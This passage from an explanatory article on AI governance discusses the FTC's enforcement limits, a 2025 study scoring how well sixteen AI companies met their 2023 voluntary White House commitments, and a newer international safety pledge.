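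The FTC also cannot normally fine a company for deceiving customers the first time. It usually obtains an order to stop, and can seek fines if the company breaks it. Presidents can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, according to Thomas, so the FTC's leaders might hesitate to sue companies over an agreement that the president regards as a personal success. They were nevertheless willing to investigate AI developers in 2026. Shareholders could also sue if a listed company such as Google, Meta or Nvidia misled them about its audits in a way that affected the share price.

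### How companies kept their promises of 2023

The Biden administration obtained similar promises in July 2023, when seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments, including to test models before release and protect model weights. Nine more companies joined later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined how well the companies had kept these commitments.

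The researchers turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. They searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 for evidence. Two of them independently scored every company on every question, producing 480 pairs of scores. The two agreed on 75.6% of the pairs and settled the rest by discussion with the other authors.

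On average, the 16 companies satisfied 53% of the questions. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Apple, which joined only in 2024, scored 13%. Five of the Accord's six signatories had also made the earlier commitments, and those five averaged 71%.

The results varied greatly by subject. Wang and colleagues found that every company had reported what its models could do, which also helps promote the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through their testing agreements. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging about 17%, and 11 of them scored zero.

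These scores measure what companies disclosed, so a company that kept its excellent security secret would have scored zero. A high score also does not show that the promise changed what a company did, because the company might have done the same without it. Some scores were too generous. Most companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but many of them did not make models that produce either.

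Vague promises caused much of the trouble. Companies committed, for example, to "empowering trust and safety teams", but nobody had said what that required. The researchers recommended precise commitments that the public could verify and that suited each kind of company. They suggested that each company publish a report six months after signing on what it had done about every promise.

The Accord is more precise than the 2023 commitments, since anyone can tell whether a company has hired an auditor by 31 December. It is no easier to verify, because the White House has not announced any requirement to publish the results. Some of the same companies have also signed a newer pledge, the Paris call for AI safety and security, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. They promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings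 and shut down systems that go wrong. OpenAI, Anthropic and Gomez's Cohere signed it, along with Canada, France and four other countries, but Google and Meta did not. It is unclear how anyone will enforce it. If the Accord's signatories followed the researchers' advice, their first reports would be due on 29 March 2027.
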